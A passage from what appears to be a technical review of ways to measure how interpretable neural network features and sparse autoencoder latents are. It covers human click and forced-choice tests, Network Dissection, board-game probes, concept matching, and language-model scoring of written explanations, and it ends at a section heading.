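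The size of the gap is less certain. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps made by another method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. The smaller supervised model fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. The SAEs could also have affected the comparison, because a second SAE trained from a different random start reproduced only about half of the latents for CLIP and DINOv3. However, leaving out the latents that did not reappear changed each model's localizability by at most 3.3 points.

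### What the scores go with

Task performance did not predict the interpretability scores, so it does not seem to explain why the foundation models are harder to interpret. Colin and colleagues compared the three interpretability measures with performance on three tasks: classifying images, labelling the regions of an image, and telling which parts belong to the same object. None of the nine correlations was statistically significant.

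That doesn't show that the two are unrelated. With only six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 in either direction to be significant, and all six correlations for the first two tasks were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. A study this small could easily miss a moderate trade-off.

The best predictor was locality, which is how much a latent's activation concentrates in a small part of the image. Across the six models, locality correlated at 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense, because a small hot area on a heatmap points to a particular thing, such as a wheel or a patch of fur, while people have to guess what the parts of a diffuse area have in common. The link with localizability is unlikely to come from the scoring formula, since random clicks do worse on local latents. Models also scored higher if they grouped objects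 into broad categories as people do, for instance by treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass.

Locality may not be the cause, however. Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar relationship in their 2023 data and found no reliable one. They studied individual neurons and channels, whereas Colin and colleagues compared averages over SAE latents, so both findings could be right. Training may be able to make features more local. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored 8.6 points higher on localizability than DINOv2. But the two models differ in other ways too, and nobody has yet run an experiment that changes only locality.

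### Confidence

In the test by Borowski and colleagues, people's confidence was a fairly good sign of their accuracy, since both were higher with photographs than with synthetic images. In the description task, confidence was a poor guide to the other measures. People were most confident about DINOv2's latents, but DINOv2 came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Across the six models, confidence correlated at only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement.

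This is a problem for any study that simply asks people whether a feature is interpretable, because that question probably measures something close to confidence. By that measure, DINOv2 would have looked like the most explainable of the six models. Colin and colleagues point out that researchers have in fact used its features as a reference for interpretable representations.

### Replacing people with a similarity measure

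Tests on people are slow and expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data partly so that others could build an automatic substitute.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tried to predict people's choices with a program that measures how similar two images look. The program compares each of the two test photographs with the nine strongly activating ones and picks the photograph with the closest match. Its agreement with people's choices reached 0.71 in the early layers of a ResNet-50, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was weaker in later layers, perhaps because units there respond to things that belong together without looking alike.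 For most of their work, they used a simpler measure, the average similarity among a unit's five most strongly activating images.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, improved on this with the Machine Interpretability Score. It uses DreamSim, a similarity measure that its developers had adjusted to match human judgements. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the sets of strongly and weakly activating examples, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the right and wrong test photographs, and $s(q, E)$ the average similarity between a photograph and a set. The program calculates

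$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

for each photograph, which is high if the photograph looks more like the strong examples than the weak ones. The probability of a right answer is then

$$P = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant that the researchers set using 5% of the units in the human data. If both photographs have the same $\Delta$, the probability is 0.5. The unit's score is the average over 20 such trials.

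The machine scores match the human results well, with a correlation of 0.98 for the models' averages and 0.80 for individual units. Because the human data are noisy, even a perfect measure could reach only about 0.82 for units. The researchers also used the scores to predict new results. They picked the untested units with the highest and lowest scores from GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, then ran the test on 236 people. As predicted, people did better on the high-scoring units than on random ones, and worst on the low-scoring units.

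Because they did not have to pay human participants, Zimmermann and colleagues could score more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Better image classifiers tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.54), which suggests that the negative correlations in the six-model study were not just noise. Wider layers tended to score higher, as expected if extra neurons reduce the need for superposition, but width may be correlated with other differences between layers. A first comparison of a layer's own units with SAE latents found no systematic difference.

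All of this assumes that the forced-choice test measures the right thing. The machine score reproduces the test's results but also its weakness, which is that both people and the program can pass by elimination. A wrong photograph that resembles the weak examples raises $P$ even if the strong examples are uninformative. The substitute that Klindt and colleagues built doesn't use the weak examples, so it avoids this problem.

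### A measure to train on

Zimmermann and colleagues aim to make networks more interpretable, as well as to save money. They write: "Whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize." If a computer can calculate an interpretability score quickly enough, training could raise that score along with the network's accuracy. They say this would require a score that changes smoothly with the network's weights, so that training can adjust the weights to raise it. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) presents automatic measures of a feature's "clarity" and "polysemanticity", among others, which are also meant for both rating and improving models.

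Training a network to improve this score could raise it without making the features more useful to people. Zimmermann and colleagues measured one ResNet-50's score throughout ordinary training. The score was above chance before training began, apparently because the untrained units depended heavily on colour. It peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as the network became more accurate. They guess that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, the easiest way to keep the score high might be to keep the simple detectors.

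The choice of score to train on also matters. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) built a different substitute for human participants. A language model reads captions of image patches, describes what a latent responds to, and predicts its activation on other patches. They compared this method's scores with a score based on image similarity across 27 combinations of SAE, image model and dataset, and found no clear correlation. A small check against people, using two latents and 14 usable images, gave a correlation of 0.62, with a plausible range of 0.13 to 0.87. The language model scored higher than the average participant on both latents, with 0.66 against 0.51 on "branches" and 0.88 against 0.63 on "water". A substitute that is better at the task than people may give high scores to features that people would struggle to understand.

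## Matching features to labelled concepts

Researchers can take images in which people have labelled many concepts and look for features that match the labels, instead of testing people on every feature. People label the images once, and a computer can then check any number of features in any number of networks.

### Network Dissection

Earlier researchers had to ask people to look at each unit in a network to count how many detected objects. Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated this in *Network Dissection* (2017). They merged several labelled image collections into one, called Broden, with 1,197 concepts that include objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

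The method treats each unit as if its job were to mark one of these concepts in every picture:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation at each location.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map of activations to the size of the labelled picture and mark the area above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked areas with the labelled areas for each concept.

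The comparison uses intersection over union, this time counting pixels instead of tokens. If $M_k(x)$ is the area that unit $k$ marks in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the area labelled with concept $c$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where the sums run over all images with labels of the same type as $c$. Suppose a unit marks 20,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 30,000, and 10,000 pixels are in both groups. The two areas together cover 40,000 pixels, so the score is 0.25.

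Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept is above 0.04. If a unit passes for several concepts, they match it only to the one with the highest score. They then count a layer's unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that at least one unit detects, so ten dog detectors add only one to the count.

The cut-off is very low. If the marked and labelled areas are the same size, only about 8% of each area needs to overlap. Part of the reason is that each unit marks only about 0.5% of all pixels, so even a unit that never marks a wrong pixel can score only about 0.1 on a colour that covers 5% of pixels. No unit can count as a detector for a colour that covers more than 12.5%. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the counts but not the ranking of networks. The counts are therefore more useful for comparing networks than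 for estimating how many units people would find explainable.

Human raters judged some of the labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, they looked at units that people could interpret and accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the descriptions written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human descriptions.

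The number of unique detectors depends on a network's task, its width and whether it uses batch normalization. Networks that learned to recognize scenes had more unique detectors than networks that learned to recognize objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. A network that learned to colour in grey pictures had almost no colour detectors. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768, along with changes to the layers after it, produced many more unique detectors at similar accuracy, but going to 1,024 or 2,048 units added little. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, lowered the count even though accuracy rose slightly.

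Among the original networks, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This count can rise just because a layer has more units. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the research, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also divided the count by the number of units, which put VGG first. GoogLeNet came first on the Machine Interpretability Score, which is an average over units.

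### Rotating the axes

A match between a unit and a concept would mean little if most directions in activation space matched some concept. Earlier research had suggested this, finding no difference between individual units and random combinations of units.

To test the idea, Bau and colleagues took the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and rotated the layer's axes at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of the old units. The rotation loses no information, and if the next layer first undoes it, the network gives exactly the same outputs. But the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

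Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network could learn from the rotated layer without undoing the rotation. They retrained the later layers from scratch, and accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. They repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, and the count fell in both.

So a neuron's axis is more likely to match a concept than a random direction is, at least in this kind of layer. The experiment also shows that two networks can behave identically and have very different numbers of explainable units, which means accuracy can't be used to measure explainability.

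It doesn't show that neurons are the best directions to look at, because random mixtures are easy to beat. A method that searches for good directions, such as an SAE, might find better ones. About a fifth of the original count remained after the rotation, so mixtures sometimes pass the test too. One mixture looked like a good head detector from its top images, but across the whole dataset it overlapped with "head" less than the best single unit did.

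### Concepts missing from the list

Network Dissection can't match a unit to a concept that isn't in Broden, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. A curve detector, for instance, has no obvious match among Broden's scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. This probably explains the poor labels in AlexNet's first layer. People could interpret 57 of its 96 units, but Broden's colours and textures described only a minority of those well. A low count may therefore mean that a layer has few explainable units, or only that Broden lacks the concepts its units detect.

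### Board games

In a board game, researchers can list every fact about the position. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used this to test SAEs on two small transformers, one for chess and one for Othello, a game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. The models had seen only lists of moves, never a board. Even so, linear probes can read the board from their activations almost perfectly. (A linear probe is a direction that researchers find by training on labelled examples.)

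Each property is a statement such as "there is a knight on f3". For chess, 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece give 768 properties. The researchers treat a latent as a yes-or-no detector, which is "on" when its activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum, and calculate its F1 score for each property:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

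For example, a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.90 give an F1 of 0.86. *Coverage* is the best latent's F1 for each property, averaged over all properties. *Reconstruction* finds every latent that has a precision of at least 0.95 for some property, predicts that a property is true whenever any of that property's latents is on, and compares the predicted board with the real one.

| Score | SAE on a model with random weights | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
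|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The SAEs clearly found something the models had learned. But in chess, most of the board can be reconstructed from their latents even though few latents track a single square well. A latent that fires for one common arrangement of pieces has high precision for each piece in it but low recall, because those pieces can be on the same squares in other arrangements. Many such latents can together show where the pieces are.

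The Othello coverage is harder to interpret. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reused the scoring method and found that it averages over 192 properties, 64 of which concern blank squares and always score zero, so the maximum is 0.667. If that also holds for the 2024 result, as Cao and colleagues imply, 0.52 corresponds to about 0.78 on a scale that goes up to 1. The probe's 0.99 is above the maximum, so it must come from a different calculation.

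Even in a game, researchers have to choose which properties to test for. The latents usually tracked "my knight" or "my opponent's knight" rather than "the white knight", so Karvonen and colleagues scored only positions where White was about to move. If they had labelled pieces by colour and scored positions on every move, a perfect detector of "my knight on f3" would have scored poorly.

Researchers can also start with each latent and look for a rule that explains it. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) did this for a model that plays on a smaller board, fitting a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions about the game) to every latent. The trees achieved an F1 above 0.99 for 35.8% of the SAE latents in the first layer, but only 6.8% in the last. An accurate tree may still have too many questions to be a short explanation, so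 these percentages don't exactly measure how many latents are explainable. Zhang estimates that the hand-made list of properties could not adequately describe 13–20% of the learned features, even though the rules of Othello are simple and fully known.

### Combining latents to match a concept

Photographs don't come with a complete list of their true properties, so researchers still depend on human labels. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched SAE latents to 312 attributes, such as bill shape, in a collection of bird photographs, and to 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes. The SAEs took whole-image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2 as input. This method checks only whether a latent fires on an image, not where, unlike Network Dissection and the test in which people click on a feature's location.

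One version of the method picks the single latent with the best F1 for each concept. This underrates an SAE when a concept is split among several latents, so Klotz and colleagues also build small groups. They pick the latent that best matches the labelled images, set aside the images it accounts for, and pick the latent that best matches the rest. They stop at three latents, or earlier if another would not improve the match. The group counts as firing when any member fires.

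Groups of latents matched labelled concepts better than single latents did, across all four types of SAE. A group can capture a concept that is split among several latents, such as "dog" split into breeds. It can't represent "striped belly" by combining a latent for stripes with one for bellies, because it would fire on every striped bird and every visible belly. Klotz and colleagues nevertheless use this example to motivate the method.

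A larger dictionary gives the program more latents to choose from, which improves the match by chance alone. Even an untrained SAE scores better as its dictionary grows, so Klotz and colleagues subtract an untrained SAE's score when they compare dictionary sizes.

A latent might also match a concept only because it responds to something that often appears with that concept. The latent that best matched "sports ball" fired most strongly on four pictures of tennis, one of which contained no visible ball. To detect such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as whether a bird has a plain or a spotted breast. Latents that match the new attribute should switch on, and those that match the old one should switch off. If the first group fires on 40% more of the edited pictures than of the originals, and the second on 30% fewer,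 the score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. For everyday scenes, the edits only remove objects.

### Which measures pass a basic check

A measure of explainability should give lower scores when there is nothing to explain. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. Their measures included three from earlier research: MS (the MonoSemanticity score), FMS (the Feature Monosemanticity Score) and CKNNA, which compares neighbours.

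| Measure | What it calculates | Result on the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Concept matching | F1 between latents and labels | Falls clearly on both |
| Edited pairs | Whether matched latents respond to the edit | Falls to near zero on both |
| MS | Similarity of the images that activate a latent | Barely changes |
| FMS | How well a predictor can link latents to labels | Barely changes on birds, but passes on everyday scenes |
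| CKNNA | Whether similar images stay similar in the SAE's latents | Falls on random activations, but rises for the untrained SAE |

The CKNNA result makes sense, because an untrained SAE can mix its inputs randomly and still keep similar images close together. Klotz and colleagues averaged MS and FMS over all latents, which these scores were not designed for. Even so, a score that barely changes when activations are random is weak evidence that an SAE's latents are explainable.

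The two new measures can disagree, even though both passed the check. For one type of SAE on the bird photographs, matching kept improving up to 2,048 latents, while the score on edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, the two measures were almost uncorrelated when the program used groups. Medium-sized dictionaries gave the best compromise.

The edited pairs are also imperfect, since latents matched to attributes that the edit should have left alone still changed in an average of 21% of cases for birds and 12% for everyday scenes. The bird figure is high, although Klotz and colleagues consider both low.

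Faults in the labels affect both measures. In one case, three of the four pictures that most activated the latents matched to "orange upperparts" showed birds with orange *underparts*. The latents may represent "orange", a valid concept that is not one of the labels for that part of the bird.

### Coherence without labels

MS needs no labels, but its scores depend on which model is used to measure how similar two images are. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that the average similarity between images was 0.52 when measured with CLIP but only 0.07 with DINOv3. The same SAE latents therefore got higher MS scores with CLIP.

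Their alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, uses only the SAE. For each latent, it takes pairs of images that activate the latent strongly enough and compares the sets of latents active on each image, again using intersection over union. If one image activates latents 1, 2 and 3 and another activates 2, 3 and 4, they share two of four latents, so the pair scores 0.5. The latent's score is the average over up to 1,000 pairs. With DINOv3 as the judge for MS, the correlation between the two scores was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 settings.

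This avoids the need for an outside judge, but similarity between whole images is still only an indirect sign that a latent has a single meaning. A latent that fires on anything red would fire on red cars, apples and dresses, which have little else in common, so it could score badly on both measures even though the word "red" describes it.

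## Scoring written explanations with language models

Researchers can test an explanation of a latent, such as "red", by checking whether a reader can use it to predict where in an image the latent fires. An SAE may have millions of latents, each needing its own explanation, so researchers have one language model write the explanations and another, often called the judge, test them.

### Explain, simulate, score

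Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this approach at OpenAI. They used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a language model from 2019. The procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages on which a neuron fires strongly, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short explanation.
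2. In a separate session, GPT-4 reads only the explanation and some passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. Researchers call this step simulation.
3. A program calculates how well the predictions match the real activations.

The score is the Pearson correlation. If $a_i$ is the real activation on token $i$, $p_i$ is the predicted one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar p$ are the averages over all tokens in all the passages, then

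$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(p_i - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}}$$

Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 2, 0 and the predictions are 0, 1, 7, 0, 0. The averages are 2 and 1.6. The top of the fraction is 40 and the bottom is about 42.3, so the score is about 0.95. Missing the weak activation on the fourth token lowers the score only slightly, because the strong activation on the third token affects it much more. But if the same predictions are shifted one token later, to 0, 0, 1, 7, 0, the score drops to 0.14. The score therefore depends heavily on predicting activation on the right token, but not on the scale of the predictions, since multiplying them all by ten leaves the correlation unchanged.

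OpenAI released GPT-4's explanations, with scores, for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. More than 1,000 explanations, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the high-scoring neurons were not very interesting, and people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) later sampled 400 of the neurons and found an average score of 0.16. These results are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-2 XL and GPT-4 are both old.

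A low simulation score is hard to interpret. The neuron may be polysemantic, or may respond to something people have no word for. GPT-4 may also have written a bad explanation of a simple neuron, or failed to apply a good one.

High scores are not conclusive either. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested whether the GPT-2 XL neurons fire on all the texts that fit their explanations and on no others. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates. Simulation can miss such errors because researchers usually run it on a mixture of random passages and those that activate the neuron most strongly, and this mixture rarely exposes an explanation that is too broad.

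### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is also expensive, because the judge has to predict a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each, using the open model Llama 70B as the judge. Predicting one token at a time would cost about $18,700. Making all the predictions in one pass would cost about $3,600, but this requires probabilities that the companies selling the strongest models did not provide.

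Paulo and colleagues argue that most of this effort is unnecessary for SAEs. A latent's activation is zero on nearly every token, so the judge mainly needs to predict whether it fires at all. They proposed several tests that need less compute, including two in which the judge answers only yes or no.

In *detection*, the judge reads the explanation and five short passages at a time, and predicts which passages fire the latent. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge checks whether all the marked tokens fit the explanation. The program marks the tokens that fire the latent, or chooses other tokens to mark if none do. For an explanation about positions in American football, particularly the tight end, the right answer is yes if the marked words are "tight end" and no if they are "about" and "men", even if the passage is about football.

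Both tests can be scored by balanced accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{firing passages accepted}}{\text{all firing passages}} + \frac{\text{non-firing passages rejected}}{\text{all non-firing passages}}\right)$$

If the judge accepts 80 of 100 firing passages and rejects 70 of 100 non-firing ones, its balanced accuracy is 0.75. This is the same as ordinary accuracy when the two groups are equal in size, but when they are unequal, it prevents a judge from scoring well by always giving the more common answer. Chen describes fuzzing tests with 20 firing passages and five non-firing ones, stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. A judge that accepts every passage in such a test is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

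Like other scores based on a small sample of non-firing text, balanced accuracy can be high even when precision is poor, if the latent is rare. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of firing passages and 10% of non-firing ones, which gives a score of 0.9. If the latent fires in one passage in a thousand, it will fire in less than 1% of the passages the judge accepts. Paulo and colleagues suggest a harder test, in which the non-firing passages come from latents similar to the one tested. They cite earlier work in which many explanations failed to distinguish a latent from similar ones.

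### Where the tests disagree

Paulo and colleagues compared the tests on 800 explanations. Fuzzing scores correlated at 0.75 with simulation scores and at 0.73 with detection scores, but detection and simulation scores correlated at only 0.44.

One explanation, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. When the word "is" was marked, the judge could match it to the explanation. Without the marks, the explanation helped little because so many sentences contain such a verb. Fuzzing can therefore give a high score to an explanation that names the right kind of word but leaves out the context in which the latent activates.

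Another latent fires on parts of web addresses that contain search terms or other parameters. Its explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing judge only had to tell marked web addresses from other marked text, while the simulation judge had to predict which part of the address would fire the latent, which the explanation didn't identify. Detection has the same weakness as fuzzing here because the judge never has to locate the firing token.

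Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations on a four-point scale to see which test comes closest to human judgement. The ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. The top rating was for explanations that describe the activation of the tokens, so the task resembled fuzzing more than detection. This may explain part of the difference. Another test, which needs even less computation, measures how similar an explanation's vector is to the vectors of the passages, but it correlated with the ratings at only 0.32.

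By 2024, models had largely caught up with people at writing explanations, at least on tests that take less compute, such as fuzzing. On 100 latents, explanations by a person and by Claude 3.5 Sonnet both had a median fuzzing score of 0.75, and Llama 70B's had 0.76. The person's explanations still scored higher on simulation, at 0.36 compared with 0.30 for Claude's and 0.29 for Llama's. When a smaller Llama model judged the same explanations, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.70, so scores from different judges aren't directly comparable.

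All of these tests are based on when a latent fires, so they can miss a latent that is easier to explain by its effects. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The texts on which it fires have no simple description, and its detection score was 0.6.

### SAEBench's version

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, included a form of detection among eight measures for comparing SAEs. They test 1,000 latents from each SAE, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* describes the steps for each latent:

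1. Collect 12 short windows of text around the strongest activations, seven windows chosen at random but with stronger activations more likely, and ten windows chosen without regard to activation.
2. Show a language model ten of the strongest windows and five of the weighted ones, with a mark on every token whose activation is above 1% of the maximum, and ask for an explanation.
3. Give the judge the explanation and the other 14 windows, shuffled and unmarked, and ask which ones fire the latent.
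4. Calculate the share of the 14 windows that the judge gets right.

The SAEBench score is ordinary accuracy, and the latent usually fires on only four of the 14 windows. A judge that always answers "none" therefore scores 10 out of 14, or 0.71. A judge that recognises one of the four firing windows and raises no false alarms scores 0.79, although its balanced accuracy is only 0.63. This makes a SAEBench score of 0.79 much less impressive than a detection score of 0.79 on groups of equal size. Karvonen and colleagues also note that automated interpretability scores often fail to distinguish between SAE designs.

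### Strong and weak examples

Researchers have to choose examples twice, first for the model that writes the explanation and then for the judge. Paulo and colleagues varied the first choice for more than 500 latents. They tested every explanation the same way, on 100 passages where the latent didn't fire and 100 where it did, ten from each tenth of its activation range. When the explainer was given examples from the whole range instead of only the strongest ones, the median fuzzing score rose from 0.73 to 0.77 and the detection score rose from 0.72 to 0.74.

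The differences can be much larger for a single latent. The explainer described one latent as responding to buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, when it was given only the strongest examples. Examples from the whole range also included "buff" and "Buffy", a television character. The broader explanation based on these examples raised the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95 and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93.

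For another latent, the strongest examples led to a better explanation. They were clearly about food, often leftovers, and the resulting explanation scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. With examples from the whole range, the explainer produced a vague explanation about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than guessing.

Explanations based on the strongest examples were generally better at ruling out passages where the feature doesn't fire, but they missed more of the weak activations. A researcher who tests these explanations only on strong activations won't see those misses. But a sample that covers the whole range may hide a clear pattern among the strong activations.

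The length of the passages also limits what the tests can find. Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer 32 tokens at a time and expected poor results on latents that depend on longer text.

### Finding the intruder

A score for a written explanation depends on both the latent and the explainer's skill. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) removed the explanation to test the latent more directly. Like the forced-choice tests on images, their test covers latents that are learnable but hard to describe.

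The judge receives five passages. Four activate the latent, all at strengths in the same tenth of its range. The fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. The activating tokens are marked in the four passages, and a similar number of random tokens are marked in the intruder. The judge has to pick the intruder, and random guessing is right 20% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 latents from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a small language model. They were right 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time on the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. They knew the test well, so other people might do worse.

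Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated at 0.83 with the human scores and were mostly lower, which suggests that the model wasn't relying on patterns that people can't see. A weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was right only 27% of the time, so the test needs a fairly capable model. Paulo and Belrose also tried a much smaller model that only compares the passages' vectors. Its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.78 after extra training for the task, and at 0.42 without it.

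The human intruder scores correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing and 0.48 with detection. A language model's scores on the intruder test correlated with the human scores at 0.75, no better than fuzzing. If bad explanations were a major source of error, fuzzing should have done worse. However, the intruder test and fuzzing both put arbitrary marks on passages that don't fire the latent, so a judge may sometimes succeed at both by noticing that the marks look random. Chen shows that the marks alone can reveal the answers in stored fuzzing tests.

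Paulo and Belrose used a variant of the test to see whether a latent's meaning changes with the strength of its activation. All five passages activate the latent, and the judge must pick out the one whose activation strength differs from the rest. If latents had one meaning and were either on or off, the judge should do no better than chance, which is 20%. Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time when one weak activation was placed among four of the strongest, and about 13% of the time when one strong activation was placed among four weak ones. The first result suggests that a latent's weak activations often look different from its strong ones.

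A judge can pass the intruder test without identifying everything the examples have in common. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, used the test on a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Each example was a stretch of a protein's amino acid chain with certain amino acids marked. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right in 34.3% of trials. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were marked was right in 36.3%. Of the 17 latents that passed with the language model as judge, 16 also passed with the rule.

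A latent that always fires on the same amino acid is explainable, but it may fire only in a particular setting, such as where the protein binds zinc. A judge can spot the intruder by its amino acid without noticing the setting. Jedryszek and Crook recommend choosing intruders with the same amino acid, which would force the judge to look beyond it. In ordinary text, an equivalent intruder would use the same word in a different sense.

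They also found that the test failed when the judge's output limit was too short. When the judge could write only 16 tokens, its accuracy on 20 latents with known meanings was 17%, slightly worse than guessing. Raising the limit to 512 tokens increased accuracy to 97%.

### How the tests compare

The table summarises the tests. Paulo and colleagues (2024) estimated the dollar costs for 100,000 latents, with Llama 70B judging 100 passages per latent.

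| Test | What the judge sees | What it answers | Score without any insight | Cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Explanation and unmarked passages | Activation on each token | 0 | 3,600 to 18,700 dollars | False alarms on text outside the sample |
| Detection | Explanation and unmarked passages | Which passages fire the latent | 0.5 | 588 dollars | Which token fires |
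| Fuzzing | Explanation and passages with marked tokens | Whether the marked tokens fit | 0.5 | 676 dollars | The context a token needs |
| SAEBench | Explanation and 14 unmarked windows | Which windows fire the latent | 0.71 (always "none") | About 9 minutes per SAE | Which token fires, and many weak activations |
| Intruder test | Five passages with marked tokens | Which passage doesn't belong | 0.2 | No explanations needed, but a capable judge | Meaning beyond an obvious shared pattern |

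Actual costs depend heavily on the model. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 latents. Writing the explanations cost $5, and scoring them by detection and fuzzing cost the other $45, or about 8 cents per latent. The estimates in the table come to 1.3 cents per latent for the same two tests.

### A check by medical experts

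*Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, November 2026) tested explanations on experts in the subject. Bouchacourt and Brison trained SAEs on the vectors that a search system uses to match medical questions with documents. MedGemma, a small medical language model, described the latents and used the descriptions to predict whether each latent would fire on new texts.

For one SAE, with about 2,400 latents that could be scored, these predictions correlated at 0.44 with the truth. A plain list of each latent's most characteristic words worked as well as a written description. Showing the judge examples of texts on which the latent fired gave a correlation of only 0.31. A strong judge can work from examples alone, as the intruder test shows, but a small judge may need a summary of them. The descriptions gave lower correlations, between 0.23 and 0.33, on five other collections of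 medical texts.

Five medical experts then did a similar task for 30 latents. They read descriptions and passages, 15 that fired the latent and 15 that didn't, and rated from 1 to 4 how likely the latent was to fire. Their averaged ratings classified 27 of the 30 passages (90%) correctly. In all three errors, the latent fired on a passage where the experts expected it not to. The correlation between the ratings and whether the latent fired was 0.81.

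With only 30 passages, the accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 74% to 97%, and Bouchacourt and Brison call the study small. Averaging five people's ratings also tends to cancel out individual mistakes, so a single expert might do worse. The most important limitation is that the 30 latents came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores. The result shows that experts can use the best explanations to predict when a latent fires, but it provides little evidence about the other 97% or so of the latents.

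## Whether the scores measure the explanation

A language model's score for an explanation depends on the network, the SAE, the test passages and the settings of the procedure, as well as on the explanation itself. To find out how much each of these affects the score, researchers replace it with something random or uninformative and run the test again. If the score barely changes, it provides little information about the part they replaced.

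### Networks with random weights

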